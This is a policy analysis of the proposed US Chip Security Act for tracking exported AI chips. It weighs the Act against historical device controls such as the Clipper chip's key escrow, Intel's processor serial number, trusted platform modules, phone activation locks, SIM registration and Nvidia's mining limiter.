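The bill had consequences in China before Congress voted on any version of it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened so it could legally be sold in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied.

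A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, as well as data centres. A built-in way to disable them, he argued, would be a "gift to hackers", because whoever found it could use it everywhere. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, as proof that such schemes fail.

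The Action Fund replies that a timed check neither reads what a chip is computing nor alters how it runs. The check would come as a publicly known software update, so it would not be a hidden way in. The supporters seem right on this point, because Reber's post argues against kill switches and secret access, and the Chip Security Act requires neither. Reber accepts optional software that the user controls.

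The Action Fund describes the software for timed checks as "controlled by the chip's owner", but if the owner can switch it off, so can a smuggler, and the regulator learns only that the chip has stopped responding. If the owner can't switch it off, the check begins to look like the "permanent flaw beyond user control" that Reber warns about, even though it can't stop the chip. Commerce could let owners switch off the software and treat a missing response as a reason to investigate. That would catch fewer smugglers, but it would answer much of Nvidia's complaint.

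### Would the check itself be a weak point?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that also opposes encryption backdoors, raised objections to the 2025 version that Reber's post doesn't cover. Because manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, a hacker who found a flaw in the location software might learn where American and allied armed forces keep their chips, or use the flaw to get into the machines. Old chips could carry the flaw for years after the makers fixed it in new ones.

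The Action Fund replies that a location check would only extend the attestation that modern AI chips already support. Building on existing attestation reduces the risk but does not remove it, because new code that responds to outside messages can contain new errors. The June text does not apply to chips in the United States, but Nvidia might well install the same software on all its chips for convenience. A separate, optional update for exported chips would be safer.

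The Center's claim that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch was overstated even in 2025. The Senate bill required officials to study ways of altering smuggled chips but did not order anyone to build them. Still, Foster's original plan gave the group reason to worry about where the study might lead.

It also warned that the mechanism would need extra components and power and would slow the chips down. This seems unlikely for a timed check, since a chip that signed 24 replies a day, at 3 ms each, would spend less than a millionth of its time on them. The objection would apply better to the hardened enclosures and security blocks that Commerce might study later.

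The Center's stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. The bill leaves that problem to BIS's November rule on rented computing power.

### Would foreign buyers go elsewhere?

American chipmakers fear that tracked chips will be harder to sell. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicted that worries about privacy and control over data would lead some countries to choose other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, gave a similar warning about competitiveness. Either prediction could prove right, but the Center does not name a buyer that has switched or threatened to.

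Supporters argue that without tracking, Washington will protect itself by blocking chip sales to whole countries. BIS's November licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries is already a step toward this. Under the June text, Commerce would tell Congress whether it could relax such rules for chips with a security mechanism. Selat might gladly accept a location check if it meant getting new chips months sooner, but the bill doesn't guarantee faster access in return.

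The Action Fund also notes that China cannot yet make enough chips to supply the rest of the world. In case that changes, the bill would require Commerce to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and ran against national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with the foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision. Requiring this evidence seems reasonable, because nobody has yet measured the feared harm to American competitiveness.

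The cost to the industry is also unmeasured. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill's new private mandates would cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only requests for information to companies that don't need an export licence. It leaves out the cost of building and running the checks, because the office does not count conditions attached to export licences as new mandates.

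A friendly government might worry instead that a foreign agency would know where its AI chips are. The Action Fund assures such buyers that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text does not guarantee this, because it allows the register of locations and users, as well as reports on chips whose locations merely haven't been confirmed. It does direct Commerce to find flexible arrangements for countries whose laws restrict the export of data. A promise to record only the country or city of each chip, rather than its address, would probably reassure more buyers than the assurance that there won't be a register.

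Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, the Korea Times reports. American lawmakers are unlikely to give this much weight, since one purpose of the Act is to keep chips out of China. But the H20 affair does show a drawback, because a feature that Congress proposed for catching smugglers gave a foreign regulator grounds to question a product that Nvidia was selling lawfully.

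### Nvidia's own measures, and Foster's next bill

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The company created a chief compliance officer role that reports to Huang and the board, and supported a law that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The Standard describes Nvidia's openness to export limits as a notable shift.

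These measures could begin sooner than the act's regulations, which might not be ready until the end of 2027. But they bind only Nvidia's customers, not AMD's, and the software requirement covers only some Nvidia customers. Nvidia could also relax the rules once Congress lost interest. Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism under the act's fourth, open-ended category, but it should first make sure that the software doesn't rely on locations that customers enter themselves.

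Foster already wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before going online. This revives the second half of his 2025 plan, which he conceded then would be technically harder than checking locations. It would also address the case of the chip in Shenzhen, which the Chip Security Act could locate but not stop. His party takes control of the House on 3 January 2027, so the proposal may get a fuller hearing than before. Reber's warnings about hackers and single points of failure would apply to this proposal, though they don't apply to the Chip Security Act.

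## What happened when the US government tried to hold the keys to encryption chips?

The Clipper chip, which Nvidia's chief security officer cited as proof that built-in access fails, encrypted telephone calls, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key could understand them. Government agencies kept the means to rebuild every chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen to calls. Storing keys with a third party is called key escrow. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 and had abandoned the whole policy by about the end of 1997.

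### A telephone the police could not tap

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone with a matching one. It scrambled calls using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published government cipher. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the government stepped in, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that tapping these calls would have been practically impossible at the time. A classified FBI report from 1992, quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned that unregulated encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals.

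People could legally encrypt their calls within the United States, but the government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Many companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak, exportable one to Americans as well. The export rules therefore gave officials a good deal of influence over the domestic market.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as an alternative to AT&T's device, which used DES encryption. AT&T recalled that model and released one with the Clipper chip, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of them at over $1,000 each.

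### The unit key and the access field

Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. DES keys had 56 bits, so trying every possible Skipjack key would have taken about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many attempts. For each call, the two devices agreed on a new session key, which both used to scramble and unscramble the conversation.

Each chip also had a permanent unit key, which it used only to encrypt a copy of the session key. The chip put this encrypted copy (80 bits) in a 128-bit access field, along with its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid. The sending chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared, and sent it at the start of the call.

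The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury served as escrow agents, each holding one part of every unit key. The first part was a random 80-bit number, and the second recorded the positions where the unit key differed from it. If four bits of the unit key were 1101 and the random number had 1011 in the same place, the second part had 0110. Neither part alone revealed anything about the key. Giving each agent half the digits would have been dangerous, because an agent who knew 40 bits would only have had to guess the other 40.

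The agencies took great care with these parts. Denning and Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* that officers from both agencies had to watch the programming of every batch of chips. If one officer had to leave the room, everyone left and locked it. The officers then took the parts back on floppy disks and put them in safes that needed two people to open.

### One lawful wiretap

Suppose the FBI wanted to tap the telephone of a suspected drug smuggler who used a Clipper device. Denning and Smid describe how this would have worked in 1994:

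1. The FBI gets a court order and takes it to the telephone company, which sends the suspect's calls to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls seem to be encrypted, agents run them through a special computer that contains the family key. The computer decrypts the access field and displays the chip's serial number, but it can't yet decrypt the conversation.
3. The FBI sends both escrow agents a certificate with the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, and the serial numbers of the chip and the computer. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is lawful.
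4. Two officers from each escrow agent carry that agent's part of the unit key to the site. They check the computer's serial number, load the parts and type in the date when the authority expires.
5. The computer combines the parts into the unit key and uses it to decrypt the session key, which in turn decrypts both sides of the call. The FBI can also decrypt any calls it recorded while it was waiting.
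6. When the surveillance ends, an FBI agent orders the computer to erase the unit key. If the escrow agents don't receive confirmation, they alert the Justice Department.

The safeguards were weaker after a key was released than before. A device's unit key never changed, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every call the device had ever made or would make. A company commenting on the draft standard for escrowed encryption pointed this out and wrote that a technical fix was possible. NIST replied that controls on the use of unit keys were outside the scope of the standard, though future chips could include some.

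### Why officials thought it a fair bargain

Most Americans' telephone calls had no protection, and Clipper offered them a cipher, Skipjack, that was much stronger than DES. The government let several outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk that it had a hidden way in or that any known attack would succeed. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) promised that the police would gain no new powers, because they would still need legal authority for every wiretap. Two separate agencies would have to release their parts of a key, so one corrupt official could not release a whole key alone.

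Escrow also made strong encryption easier to export. In February 1994 the government allowed exports of Clipper products to most countries while keeping tight controls on other strong encryption, so a manufacturer could sell the same strong product at home and abroad. A company that mainly feared business rivals or foreign spies would have been better off with Clipper than with an unprotected telephone, as long as it trusted the agencies with its keys.

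The plan was weak because criminals had no reason to buy a device that the police could tap. Twenty individuals and one industry group told NIST this, but NIST replied only that the administration wanted to encourage widespread use of escrow devices. Widespread use might have caught careless criminals, but careful ones would have used other encryption unless the government banned it.

The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) denied any intention of restricting encryption in the US or requiring a particular technology. Yet the FBI's 1992 report had argued for a ban on encryption that the police couldn't read. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later obtained documents that, according to its *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, prove conclusively that the FBI wanted to make Clipper-type encryption compulsory.

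### A secret cipher, a short checksum and few buyers

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarises 298 comments from industry and individuals, nearly all hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed Clipper, had collected 225 of them, so they were not a fair sample of public opinion. But 15 of the 22 industry organisations that responded were worried about the secret cipher, and some commenters objected that nobody could evaluate a cipher they couldn't see.

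The government could not easily agree to publish Skipjack, because anyone could then have used the strong cipher without the escrow. For the same reason, Skipjack had to stay inside a chip that was hard to reverse-engineer. NIST reported estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to do this to the existing chip.

In 1994 Blaze found another weakness, a 16-bit checksum that was too short to protect the access field. A determined user could get another chip to accept a false field, and so use the strong cipher without giving the police anything they could use. The flaw undermined the government's access but didn't harm users' privacy. NIST replied that its researchers had known about the method and accepted the risk because it took a lot of time and trouble. Denning and Smid add that it was too slow for live telephone calls. Even so, the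 story made the front page of the New York Times and damaged a scheme that depended on public confidence in its designers.

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper in any case, because software could increasingly encrypt calls and files at almost no cost, while Clipper needed special hardware. The government also had to pay for the escrow system, which NIST expected to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

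In 1996 the administration tried again under the name "key recovery". Private companies would now hold the keys, and customers who lost their own could recover them. The government would let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years, instead of the usual 40-bit, if they promised to build key recovery into future products. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop it, though it is unclear how many meant to deliver. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a founding member, wrote in the New York Times in 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

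The policy also needed other countries to take part, but few would. Jarvis and Martin report that France supported it in talks at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. Britain backed the United States at first but drew back after a change of government in 1997. That May, the OECD issued guidelines that did not support escrow, and in October the European Commission rejected escrow outright.

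Members of Congress introduced some bills to promote escrow and others to free encryption from most controls, but Congress passed none of them. In a 1996 report that Congress had ordered, the National Research Council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States. The administration removed almost all export restrictions on retail encryption products in September 1999.

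### Which cause sank it?

Historians disagree about why the policy failed partly because they date the failure differently. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. But the administration pursued escrow in other forms for another three years, so the flaw cannot explain why it gave up on escrow altogether. Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that escrow would have failed anyway.

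Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people for interviews, and 11 agreed, including former officials, executives and campaigners. Most of them considered industry's opposition important. Microsoft led a lobbying campaign, warning that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could get the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning, who had been one of Clipper's best-known supporters, gave a similar answer.

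Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He blamed public anger over privacy and court rulings against the export controls on encryption, including one that treated computer code as protected speech. But McConnell recalled that the policy papers for senior officials never mentioned those cases as relevant. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the government announced Clipper, thought privacy groups could not have won without industry on their side. A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields had given more weight to the conflict with Congress than the interviewees did.

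Jarvis and Martin conclude that the fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. Their account of the 1997 decision is the most convincing, though it relies on the memories of 11 people, some with reputations to defend, more than twenty years after the events. Industry's prediction of lost sales was also never tested. Baker suggested that the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been stored there, under the control of Turkish courts, but said nobody wanted to try this.

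The industry argument worked because buyers had alternatives. In June 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. Foreign governments then refused escrow, which made it much harder to argue that buyers would have to accept it everywhere.

### The cryptographers' objection

In May 1997 a group of prominent cryptographers published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. An industry-funded campaign group had coordinated the work, but the argument does not depend on its funding. When an ordinary encrypted call ends, both devices can destroy the session key, leaving no key to steal. Escrow requires someone to keep a means of recovering it. A large store of such keys is worth far more to a thief than any one user's key, and its theft might go unnoticed.

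The second part of the argument is about complexity. Clipper began with two escrow agents and one kind of telephone device. A national system would have had to handle many products, many key holders and requests from police forces across the country, since 37 states had their own wiretap laws. Every key holder would have had to recognise a genuine request and answer it quickly. The cryptographers wrote that building this securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field", as Jarvis and Martin quote them.

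The plans for Clipper show how speed and security conflict. At first, officers carried disks between safes by hand. In the final system, the escrow agents would have sent key parts over a network so that police could decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request. The network would also have given attackers a new way in.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by many of the same cryptographers, repeated the argument after American officials objected to Apple and Google encrypting phones by default. It added that modern systems discard their session keys so that someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Police access would mean giving up that protection. It also raised the question of which governments would get access, since a phone made by an American company might belong to a British citizen travelling in China.

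These reports show that escrow adds risk, but not that the risk always outweighs the benefit to the police. Whether it does depends partly on how often encryption defeats an investigation. Blaze notes that in 2010 the authorities encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never kept them from the evidence. But those figures predate phones that encrypt their contents by default, and Baker argues that criminals and terrorists now exploit strong encryption much as the NSA had predicted.

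NIST formally withdrew the Clipper standard in October 2015, but governments have kept seeking other ways to access encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then unlocked it with outside help. British officials have suggested secretly adding a government participant to encrypted chats, and others have proposed scanning images on people's devices for child sexual abuse material. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access. The United States objected, and Britain reportedly issued a narrower order covering only British users. The dispute was still unresolved at the start of 2026.

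### How far does the comparison hold for AI chips?

Neither a location check nor an operating licence requires access to a customer's code or data. An authority could locate and license all of Selat Compute's chips in Johor without learning what the Singapore software firm was doing with them. The main privacy objection to Clipper, that the government could listen in, therefore does not apply to these two controls.

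The comparison with Clipper applies much better to hardware that inspects the work, such as the guarantee processor in a FlexHEG device. The designers intend the processor to release only a signed answer about the work, but firmware updates could change what it releases. A customer would have to trust those updates for as long as it used the chip, much as a Clipper user had to trust whoever held the keys.

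The danger of central secrets also varies:

| Scheme | What the authority learns | What a thief would want | What the thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The conversation | Both parts of the unit keys | Listen to past and future calls |
| Location check | Where the chip is | Control of the landmark servers, or the register of locations | Hide a smuggled chip, or find a sensitive site |
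| Operating licence | Which chip runs, and for how much work | The licensing key | Unlock chips |
| Inspection of the work | Whatever the firmware reports | The key that signs firmware | Change what the device reports, or stop the chip |

Location checks are the least vulnerable to key theft. Clipper's escrow agents had to store secrets because the police needed the unit key itself. A landmark server needs only the chips' public keys, which would be no use to a thief. The manufacturer should not keep copies of the chips' secret keys, because that would remove this advantage.

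Licensing needs a central secret, and the authority would use it far more often than Clipper's agents would have used theirs. If a million chips each needed a new licence every 11.6 days, the authority would have to sign about 86,000 a day. By comparison, the 3,194 wiretaps of 2010 averaged about nine a day. Officers could not open a double-locked safe 86,000 times a day, so a machine would have to sign the licences automatically, which would give an intruder more opportunities to misuse it. The cryptographers' warnings about complexity and concentrated targets therefore apply almost fully to licensing. However, the harm would be easier to repair than the theft of a private conversation, which cannot be undone, because the authority could replace a stolen licensing key, at least in the firmware design.

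The argument that defeated escrow in 1997 is weaker for AI chips. Someone who disliked Clipper could download free encryption software or buy a foreign product, but a developer who dislikes the lock on an AI chip needs other hardware, and few companies can make a comparable chip. If every exported chip had the controls, they also wouldn't depend on suspects choosing to use them. But this difference will last only as long as alternatives are scarce. If Chinese manufacturers could supply other countries with good chips in quantity, American companies could make the same case to Congress that Microsoft made.

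Foreign trust may be harder to win now than it was in 1993. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 appeared to confirm that the agency had planted a weakness in an international encryption standard. A buyer in Malaysia might reasonably doubt an American promise that a chip reports only its location. Baker's idea of storing keys in the buyer's country could help. For example, if several regulators had to sign each operating licence, one of them could be Malaysian.

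The Chip Security Act would again use export rules as leverage, by having the Commerce Department consider easier exports for chips with a security mechanism. The key-recovery bargain of 1996 shows how this can go wrong, because companies got permission to export stronger encryption in return for promises that many may never have intended to keep. The department would do better to relax its rules only for chips whose mechanism already works.

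One way to find out whether a mechanism works is to let outsiders test it, as the NSA did. The agency gave Blaze one of its newer escrow devices and agreed that he could publish whatever he found, which is how the public learned about the checksum. Clipper's designers could not publish their cipher without defeating its purpose, but a timed location check doesn't need the same secrecy because it relies on the speed of light and a signature that anyone can verify. Nvidia could publish its method and let outsiders try to cheat it before any government relies on the results.

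## What happened to other schemes that tied machines to identities?

Few people bought the telephone device that contained the Clipper chip, so the chip is a limited guide to controls on machines that people already want. Since 1999, companies and governments have attached serial numbers, account locks and people's names to machines that sold in the millions. Some of these schemes collapsed quickly, while others are now so common that few owners notice them.

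### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its new processor for personal computers, would contain a unique number that software could read. Intel said the number would make online shopping more secure. The South China Morning Post reported that it could also help software companies stop customers from installing one copy of a program on several machines.

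The number identified only a processor, but a shop that already had a customer's name could link the two. Because every website would see the same number, companies could have combined their records. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, the group's Barry Steinhardt compared it to a Social Security number that would follow people through cyberspace. Privacy groups called for a boycott and parodied Intel's advertising slogan as "Big Brother Inside". The Center for Democracy and Technology, another campaign group, prepared a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Dutch trade paper Computable.

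Some of the alarm was exaggerated. The ACLU repeated a newspaper's claim that a computer would automatically send out its serial number whenever it was switched on and connected. But a PC maker's manual explained that a website could read the number only if the user let it download a program to do so. Intel also promised not to keep a master list matching names to numbers. That promise didn't bind websites, though, and a shop could have refused customers who turned the number off.

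Intel disabled the serial number after the boycott began. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) reported in April 2000 that the company had left the number out of its next processor, along with support for digital certificates that banks would have liked. An unnamed Intel source told McCullagh that the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". This is one anonymous account, but it fits Intel's decision to sell the new chip without a serial number later that year. Hardly anyone complained when the feature disappeared, because buyers had got almost nothing from it.

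### Trusted computing and the owner as adversary

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought the serial number was a first step toward a monitoring function in Intel's main processors. According to his *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Intel had planned to build in this function by 2000, but after the public reaction it set up a consortium with Microsoft and others instead. The consortium, later called the Trusted Computing Group, designed a separate security chip, now known as the trusted platform module (TPM). IBM was selling laptops with one by May 2002.

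The module records a digital fingerprint of the computer's hardware and software as it starts. It can then withhold secret keys if the fingerprint is wrong, or sign an attestation of the fingerprint for someone elsewhere to check. A film studio, for example, could send films only to computers that proved they were running a player that prevents copying, so an owner who altered the player would get no more films.

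Anderson warned that this would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. In his example, a law firm that receives protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to move the files to a rival word processor, so it would probably stay and pay whatever the software company charged. He also expected courts and governments to order the remote deletion of documents they disliked.

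Owners could turn the module off, but Anderson thought most would leave it on, because their protected files and bank accounts would stop working without it. He also saw a military use. At a meeting in Berlin, he imagined an American president in 2010 with two buttons, one that launched missiles at China and one that turned off all of China's PCs. A heckler asked about the button for Europe's PCs. Buyers of AI chips in friendly countries might have much the same worry today.

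The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took a more favourable view of the hardware. In *Trusted Computing*, its technologist Schoen (2003) accepted that most of the new features would protect people against viruses and intruders. He objected to attestation because it could also protect a computer against its owner. At the time, some banks' websites claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by making another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the banks could have detected this.

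Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer produce an attestation that described different software from what was running. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner didn't know about, but nobody else could use attestation to dictate what the owner ran. Schoen admitted that outsiders could no longer rely on attestation to catch cheats in online games, or to trust results from a computer whose owner they distrusted.

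For AI chips, Schoen's proposal would remove the whole value of the control. If Selat Compute could override an attestation, it could report approved firmware while running a version that ignored its operating licences. The proposal would only suit features that protect Selat from other people, such as a check that nobody has tampered with its chips in transit.

A contributor to Stanford CIS (2003), the university's centre for internet law, compared the override with a law against misusing attestation and could not decide between them. The law would let attestation work against the owner for approved purposes but forbid others, such as shutting out competitors. However, a company could disguise an anti-competitive purpose as a security measure. A similar rule for AI chips might allow BIS to check a chip's location but forbid Nvidia from using the same check to block lawful resales.

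The industry did not adopt the owner override. In Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the EFF reported that the companies had resisted it despite regular contact. The Trusted Platform Module spread anyway. The Trusted Computing Group claims that it is now in more than two billion devices, and Microsoft calls it a "non-negotiable" requirement of Windows 11, according to Neowin's *Microsoft: TPM 2.0 requirement in Windows 11 is a 'non-negotiable' standard*. A new Windows computer almost certainly contains one, according to ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*.

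Anderson's worst predictions for the PC have not come true. Microsoft (2003) still planned to include an ambitious version of trusted computing in its next operating system, but it never appeared in the planned form. Most people who benefit from the module do so through disk encryption, which keeps a thief from reading a stolen laptop. But the module now works against some owners. CNAS notes that many video games use it to prevent cheating, one of the uses that an owner override would have ruled out.

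The same hardware can serve its maker or its owner, depending on who chooses the keys it accepts. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasts a module that runs only software approved by its maker with one that lets the owner choose whose signatures to accept. Phones and games consoles mostly adopted the first design. PCs still largely let owners run the software they choose, which may be why the module's spread caused so little protest.

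### Did phone locks reduce theft?

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It ties an iPhone to its owner's account, so a thief who erases the phone can't set it up again without the account password. The phone has to contact Apple during setup, so Apple can refuse to activate it. At first owners had to turn the lock on themselves, but Apple made it the default a year later, PYMNTS reports. California required phone makers to turn such locks on by default from July 2015, according to Fortune's *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch* (2014).

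Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the twelve months after Apple introduced the lock. Another account of the same officials' figures, *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*, gives these percentages for the two years from January 2013, so it is unclear which months the officials compared.

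Robberies and thefts of all kinds in San Francisco also fell, by 22 per cent from 2013 to 2014, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. iPhone thefts fell by 40 per cent, so the lock could account for at most about 18 of those 40 percentage points, assuming that iPhone thefts would otherwise have followed the general trend. The true share might be a little higher, because the total includes phone thefts, and other robberies and thefts must therefore have fallen more slowly.

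Thieves may also have turned to other phones. FindLaw reports that robberies involving Apple products in New York fell by 19 per cent in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 51 per cent. Samsung did not add its own lock until April. Some of the rise could reflect more people owning Samsung phones. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised in Priezkalns's *Smartphone ‘Kill Switch’ Is No Cure for Crime*, found that iPhone thefts in Seattle rose by 32 per cent in the six months after Apple's lock appeared, although they fell in three other cities.

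The lock was optional for most of this period, so these figures could understate its effect when nearly every phone has it. The lock probably reduced iPhone thefts, but by much less than the headline percentages.

The lock did not keep theft down permanently. London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, a decade after Apple made it standard. In LBC's *'You need to give up'*, Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, claimed that about 80 per cent of stolen phones used to be reactivated abroad, and he blamed security flaws. The trade could pay well enough for recruiters on Snapchat to offer children up to £380 to steal one iPhone, according to LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*.

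Apple strengthened its protections worldwide in 2026, as Carey reports in *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (2026), and began sharing data with the Met. Rowley said in June that at most 20 per cent of stolen phones were now being reactivated. That would be a remarkable improvement, but it is a police claim about a project the police helped to start. The Met wants a law requiring phone companies to publish reactivation figures.

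The number of thefts is weaker evidence that Apple's change worked. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), London had 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August 2026, 19 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. But the total had already fallen by 12 per cent in 2025, before Apple's change, and the police had meanwhile sent out drones and fast electric bikes and raided shops that handled stolen phones. The Met had earlier reported a fall of 20.6 per cent for January to May. Subtracting those figures from the January to August totals gives a fall of about 16 per cent for June to August, so the decline did not speed up over the summer.

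Criminals have also changed their methods. The Met reports that they increasingly contact victims, posing as a trusted organisation or making threats, to get the password that unlocks the phone. Others sell the phone's parts. Smugglers of AI chips might likewise find it easier to bribe someone who can obtain valid operating licences than to break the lock.

In *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California*, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that the state's law let the police disable phones, and he worried that hackers might learn to do the same. The lock therefore protected owners from thieves but required them to trust more people not to disable their phones.

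### Putting a name to every phone line

A SIM card identifies a phone line to the network. SIM-card registration rules tie that line to a person by requiring shops to record the buyer's identity before selling a card. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, has counted more than 150 countries with such a rule. Governments hope it will help police trace kidnappers and extortionists, who could otherwise buy an anonymous prepaid card and throw it away after one call.

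There is little evidence that compulsory SIM registration reduces crime. The GSMA reported in 2016 that no empirical study had shown a direct link between the two. Its members have to pay for collecting the records, so it is not neutral. A register might also help the police solve particular cases without reducing the total number of crimes. But criminals can use a stolen phone, a foreign card or a card registered to someone else, and in each case police using the register will be led to the wrong person.

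Mexico has tried three times to register mobile phone users. Its first register began in 2009. People could sign up by text message, which made it easy to give a false name, and some registered as the president, Felipe Calderón. Mexican Senate figures quoted by the GSMA showed that extortion calls rose by 40 per cent and kidnappings by 8 per cent between 2009 and 2010. Drug-related violence was increasing at the time, so these figures don't show that the register made crime worse, but its supporters couldn't use them as evidence that it worked. Congress abolished the register after about three years.

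In 2021 Congress approved a stricter register that would have included biometric data, such as fingerprints. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, before it began operating, because it intruded too far on privacy. A 2025 telecommunications law revived registration, which began in January 2026 and requires an official identity document and the holder's population-register number. The original rules gave people with existing lines until the end of June to register or lose service. One year of crime figures would be too little to judge the law's effect.

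The Mexican case suggests that such a register can return after it has failed, because the police still want it and a new government can blame the previous design. Cloud providers that record their customers' identities without verifying them can draw a more practical warning from the false names in the first register.

### A limit on mining cryptocurrency

Nvidia's mining limiter tied gaming cards to a kind of work rather than to a person. In early 2021, people who wanted graphics cards for games could hardly find any, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying them to run repetitive calculations day and night in return for digital coins. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 card to run games normally but to detect the calculations used for Ethereum, then the most profitable currency to mine on such cards, and do them at about half speed.

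Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer operates the card) checked one another so that nobody could remove the limit on mining speed. Within weeks of the launch in February 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver without the limit. The company extended the limiter to other new cards in May. Independent developers had recovered about 70 per cent of the full mining speed by August, and they recovered all of it in May 2022, a little over a year after the launch. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, which left little reason to limit mining speed or to bypass the limit.

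Miners wanted to break the limit because doing so could double a card's earnings. One developer could publish a method that everyone could use without a laboratory or special skill. A lock that slowed only AI training would, like the limiter, have to detect the type of work, and the reward for defeating it would be much larger.

### Who gains, and who can refuse?

| Scheme | Who gains most | Can the owner refuse? | Devices covered | Who wants to evade it |
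|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor serial number | Online shops and software companies | Yes, though a shop might object | Pentium III computers | People who want privacy |
| Trusted platform module | Owners, but also software companies | Usually, at a growing cost | Over two billion, by the industry's count | Game cheats, among others |
| Activation lock | Owners | Yes, but it is on by default | Most iPhones in use | Thieves and exporters |
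| SIM registration | Police | Only by giving up the line or cheating | Phone lines in over 150 countries | Criminals and people who want privacy |
| Mining limiter | Gamers and Nvidia | Only by buying another card | Some gaming cards of one generation | Miners |

Owners accept locks that protect them. The activation lock and the trusted platform module both spread as defaults that people could refuse, but most had no reason to. Intel's serial number offered buyers little, and a boycott ended it because Intel lost almost nothing by dropping it. A location check on AI chips is closer to the serial number in how little it offers owners, unless it brings them a benefit such as quicker export approval.

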